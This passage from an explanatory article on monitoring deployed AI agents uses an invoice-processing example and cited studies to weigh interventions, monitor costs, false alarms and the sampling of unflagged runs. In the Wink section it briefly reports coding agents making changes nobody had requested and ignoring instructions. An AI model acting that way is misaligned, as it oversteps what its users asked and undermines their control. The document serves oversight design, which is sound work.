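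A check that takes little computation can be useful for choosing which runs get a more demanding check, even if it raises many false alarms. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this with classifiers that look for policy violations in its models' output. Running a light check on all traffic and the heavier analysis only on suspicious cases cut the extra computation from 23% to about 1%. In the invoice example, a second reviewer would read only 189 runs instead of 1,000, but would never see the 23 wrong sums the monitor missed.

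### Five ways to respond

| Response | What happens to the run | Where it could suit the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The agent carries on, and the checks keep running | It has clicked on the wrong folder and may soon notice |
| Retry | The agent starts again from the beginning | Its sum doesn't match the invoices |
| Roll back | The harness restores an earlier state, and the agent continues from there | A figure without a source appears late in a long run |
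| Stop | The harness ends the run without an answer | The agent is stuck in a loop |
| Ask a person | The run waits for a decision | A file won't open |

Retrying and rolling back can correct a slip, but Dubey's repair experiments suggest that neither helps when a tool is broken. Rolling back also undoes only what the harness controls, so it can't recall an email that has already reached a supplier.

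A person who gets an alarm needs a clear question. Jarmak recommends that the request name the outcome at stake, ask something that takes one line to answer, and explain why the system can't decide. The invoice agent's request could be: "One invoice won't open, and nothing else in the folder gives its amount. Should I report €60,333 without it or wait for a new copy?" The person should also be able to reject the work or ask for more evidence. If a colleague pays one of the invoices by hand while the agent is waiting, the agent has to reread the folder before it resumes.

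### Errors that agents correct on their own

Agents often recover from errors without help. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, studied 1,259 runs in which agents operated websites and desktop programs. Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers checked every annotation. The agents resolved 725 of the 1,403 errors (52%) by themselves.

| | Desktop tasks | Web tasks |
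|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,202 | 201 |
| Resolved without help | 659 (54.8%) | 66 (32.8%) |
| Median time to recover | 2 steps | 3 steps |
| Longest recovery | 78 steps | 48 steps |

The web tasks used a different model and harness, so errors on them may not be inherently harder to recover from. The model did matter on desktop tasks, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 65.9%.

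In one run, an agent looking for a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA". It noticed the problem one step later and reopened the airline's site three steps after that. Agents typically noticed an error after about one step, but the time they took to correct it varied much more. In *FeatureArc*, by contrast, coding agents rarely noticed faults from earlier stages, probably because a wrong click changes the screen, while a faulty function can remain in a program without producing any message.

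Recovering from an error doesn't guarantee that the task succeeds. In the 727 runs that contained errors, agents completed the task 60.0% of the time when they resolved every error, 18.0% when they resolved only some, and 20.6% when they resolved none. Agents that resolved only some errors thus did no better than those that resolved none. The remaining errors may not have caused the failures, because a run with only some errors resolved must have had at least two, and its task may have been harder to begin with.

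After resolving one error, agents resolved 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that the first recovery helps with the second. A given agent may also find some types of error easy to fix, and so fix them both times.

Intervening at the first sign of trouble would interrupt many agents that need no help. About half of the recoveries on desktop tasks took no more than two steps, so waiting two steps would let agents correct roughly a quarter of all errors themselves. But waiting is a poor choice if the agent's next step is a payment.

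Duan and colleagues also built a program that predicts, from the goal and up to five recent steps, whether an agent will resolve an error. Depending on the agent's model, it identified 59% to 75% of the errors that stayed unresolved, and 70% to 72% of its warnings were correct. They didn't intervene, so the study doesn't show whether help at those moments would have led to more completed tasks.

### When intervening does harm

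In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict failure during a run. It had an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When the model predicted a risk of failure above 60%, the harness either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

The results depended heavily on the agent. On questions that required several documents, undoing actions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38%, while GLM-4.7 stayed at about 70%. Qwen-3-8B fell from 57% to 51% in one set of runs, and to 49% when the harness intervened equally often but at random, so accurate predictions made little difference. Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, in runs where the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately. A single rollback often led the agent to abandon a correct answer and start an unnecessary search.

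The trade-off is the same as in self-correction. If a share q of runs fail without intervention, and intervention rescues a share r of those but causes a share b of the others to fail, it helps only if q > b/(r + b). In a pilot on simulated household tasks, Qwen failed 89% of the time, with r = 12% and b = 56%. The threshold was therefore 0.56/0.68, or about 82%, so intervention could be expected to help. In the full test it did, by at most 2.8 percentage points.

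Vasudev and colleagues recommend trying interventions on about 50 tasks before using them. This takes little compute, but an agent that fails 89% of the time succeeds on only five or six of 50 tasks, which is too few to measure b precisely. They also calculated that on the document questions, a perfect predictor, which would intervene only in runs that would otherwise fail, would have raised success by 4 to 8 percentage points. Letting the agent finish two runs and always choosing the better one would have raised it by 7 to 11.

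Dubey's rules avoided this harm because they flagged only wrong answers, and only after the agent had finished, so b was zero. A check during a run can do harm even when it finds a real error, because the agent might have corrected that error itself.

Agents can also stop following advice as a run goes on. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a diagnosis of their failed run before they tried again. At first, 99% of the new runs followed the advice, but only 71% did by the fifth tool call and less than half by the thirteenth. Repeating the corrections during the run added 12 percentage points to the share of failed banking tasks that the agents repaired. Across three kinds of customer service, the full method repaired 69% of failed tasks, compared with 43% for simply trying again. However, it used a test suite's verdict to decide which runs to repeat and when to stop,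 and the accounts department has no such verdict on this morning's invoices.

### Evidence from a deployed system

Most of these experiments used test suites, but Meta has tried interventions on its own engineers' work. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that reads a coding agent's run every few steps and adds advice if it detects trouble, without making the agent wait. Classifiers found trouble in 29% of about 43,000 runs. The agent had failed to follow instructions in 16%, mishandled tools in 14%, made changes nobody had requested in 7% and got stuck in loops in 5%, and some runs had more than one of these problems.

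When Wink intervened once in a run, the agent recovered in 91% of cases, according to another language model. That figure is poor evidence that the advice works, because many of those agents would have recovered anyway. A 15-day experiment, which divided live traffic equally between agents with and without Wink, gives a better idea of its effect:

| Measure | Change with Wink |
|---|---|
| Share of tool calls that failed | From 5.29% to 5.07% |
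| Text processed per session | −5.3% |
| Times an engineer had to step in, per session | −4.2% |

These are modest but useful gains for a system that runs automatically, though they don't show whether the agents wrote correct code more often. Nanda and colleagues also found that advice sometimes arrived after the agent had recovered, and that advice about following instructions could make the agent stop and ask the user more questions.

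### What tests and checks cost

A small model with invented prices shows how to compare the cost of tests before release with the cost of checks during live work, including the time people spend on alarms. The department processes N batches a year, and one fault makes a share q of the sums wrong. Each wrong sum that goes out costs H.

A test suite costs W a year to write and run. With probability s, it exposes the fault before release and the developers fix it. A check costs V a year, and each alarm takes A of a bookkeeper's time. The yearly gains are

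suite: sNqH − W,

check: Nqd(H − A) − N(1 − q)fA − V.

Let N = 1,000, q = 1%, H = €300, A = €10, W = €900, s = 60% and V = €400. Without any protection, ten wrong sums would cost the department €3,000.

| Method | Harm prevented | Writing and running | Handling alarms | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | €1,800 | €900 | €0 | €900 |
| Rule with 90% detection and 1% false alarms | €2,700 | €400 | €189 | €2,111 |
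| Monitor with 54% detection and 17% false alarms | €1,620 | €400 | €1,737 | −€517 |

The rule is the best use of money here. The monitor loses money because bookkeepers spend so much time on false alarms, and it would pay for itself only if each wrong sum cost more than about €400.

A different fault can reverse this ranking. If the error comes from an undated price list, the rule prevents nothing and loses about €500, while the suite still gains €900 if it has the same 60% chance of exposing the fault. The cost per run also matters, because running a second language model at €3 per batch would cost €3,000 a year, as much as all the harm it could prevent, while a suite's cost doesn't depend on how many batches the agent handles.

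The gains also overlap. Once the rule is in place, the fault costs the department only €300 for the one wrong sum that gets through and €90 for handling nine real alarms. Adding the suite would save 60% of that, or €234, which is less than its €900 cost. But the same suite may expose several other faults, and the savings from catching them could easily make up the difference.

### Actions that can't be undone

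In the model, an alarm always comes early enough to prevent the whole loss. If the agent also pays the invoices, the rule runs after the payment, and the department can recover only half of the money, the rule's gain falls from €2,111 to €761, less than the suite's €900. Holding each payment until the rule has run restores the full gain but delays the payment slightly. Late alarms don't reduce the suite's gain, because testing beforehand prevents the payment from going wrong.

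Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published in September 2025 by an organisation that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, bases its recommendations on similar reasoning. It calls for automated systems that monitor an agent as it works and either halt it or alert a person. The amount of monitoring should depend on three things:

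- the stakes, such as access to financial data or effects on someone's health
- reversibility, since nobody can easily take back a transfer, a deletion or a sent message
- the agent's freedom, such as whether it chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions.

No single check catches everything, so Partnership on AI recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps. For the invoice agent, this could mean approving the list of payments, confirming each transfer with the bank, and watching for two payments to the same supplier. Partnership on AI also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly calibrated monitor can overwhelm the people who use it. Its report includes a way to set priorities but no measurements of how many failures such a system would catch.

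*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise proposes leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules and sending irreversible or unfamiliar ones to people. If reviewers get more requests than they can handle, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Otherwise, reviewers may spend as much effort on minor oddities as on critical failures, as *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) points out.

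### What NIST found missing

Organisations that want to follow such advice have few established methods to choose from. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Their report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), came out in March. It supports monitoring after release because controlled tests can't cover everything that happens in real use, but it mostly lists unsolved problems instead of prescribing methods.

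The invoice agent has several of these problems. The correct answers for checking live work are often late, expensive or unavailable. Organisations need a baseline for normal performance and a threshold for reviewing deviations from it. One workshop participant said it was unclear what the plan is once somebody detects an anomaly. Others asked how often to monitor a system and how to balance automatic checks with human ones.

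Partnership on AI reported in *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* that current agent frameworks don't consistently produce the records companies need for monitoring.

Rao and colleagues want findings from live use to improve the tests that developers run before release. This requires someone to establish the right answer for at least some live runs.

### Checking runs that raised no alarm

The accounts department could do this by having bookkeepers work out the right totals for some of the agent's batches. If they examine only flagged runs, they learn how many alarms are false but not how many errors the monitor misses. Jarmak therefore recommends also examining a sample of runs that raised no alarm.

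Return to the monitor that flags 189 of 1,000 batches. The bookkeepers examine all 189 and find 27 wrong sums. They then pick 100 of the 811 unflagged batches at random and find three more. The estimated number of missed errors is

811 × 3/100 ≈ 24,

so the monitor's estimated detection rate is 27/(27 + 24), or about 53%.

An estimate based on three errors is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate among unflagged batches runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%, which means between 5 and 69 missed errors and a detection rate between 28% and 84%. If the bookkeepers examined 400 unflagged batches and found 12 errors, the interval for the detection rate would narrow to roughly 39% to 68%. Even if they found no errors in a sample of 100, the monitor could still have missed up to about 24 errors among the 811 unflagged batches, by the rule of three.

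The bookkeepers also have to weight their results, because they checked every flagged batch but only about one in eight of the others. They found 30 wrong sums in the 289 batches they examined, or 10.4%, which overstates the agent's error rate. The correct estimate is 27 + 24 = 51 errors in 1,000 batches, or 5.1%.

To catch faults like the outdated price list, the bookkeepers need information from outside the record, so for some batches they may have to call the supplier.

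Reviewers can also make mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests planting known errors in the work they receive and counting how many they catch. If the bookkeepers catch eight of every ten planted errors, and real errors are equally hard to find, the 51 errors they found suggest a true total of about 64. A random sample may also help reviewers stay familiar with ordinary work, since it consists mostly of such work. Jarmak warns that people who handle only rare anomalies can lose that familiarity.

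### From live runs to test cases and back

Any batch can become a test case once the bookkeepers have established its correct total. Batches with confirmed alarms are good candidates because they contain errors the agent has made. But a suite built only from these batches would test only for errors that the checks already catch. The three errors from the random sample are more valuable because they show what the monitor misses. Complaints are another source of test cases, and Huo and colleagues recommend linking each user's report to the record of the run and giving priority to failures that are frequent or costly.

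The labelled batches can also improve the checks by showing which scores should raise an alarm. A bookkeeper's €10 check is worthwhile if the risk of a wrong sum, multiplied by its €300 cost, is more than €10, so the department should flag every run with a risk above 3.3%. It can use labelled batches to convert a monitor's score into an estimate of this risk. If 12 of 300 labelled runs with scores between 0.4 and 0.5 were wrong, the risk in that range is about 4%, and the department should flag those runs. The labelled runs have to be a random sample of the runs with such scores, or the estimate will be off in the same way as the unweighted 10.4%.

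The right threshold depends on what the agent does next. If a wrong payment would cost €30,000 and nobody could recover the money, a €10 check would be worthwhile at any risk above 0.03%. Few monitors could show that a run's risk is that low, so a bookkeeper should check every such payment before the agent makes it, even without an alarm.
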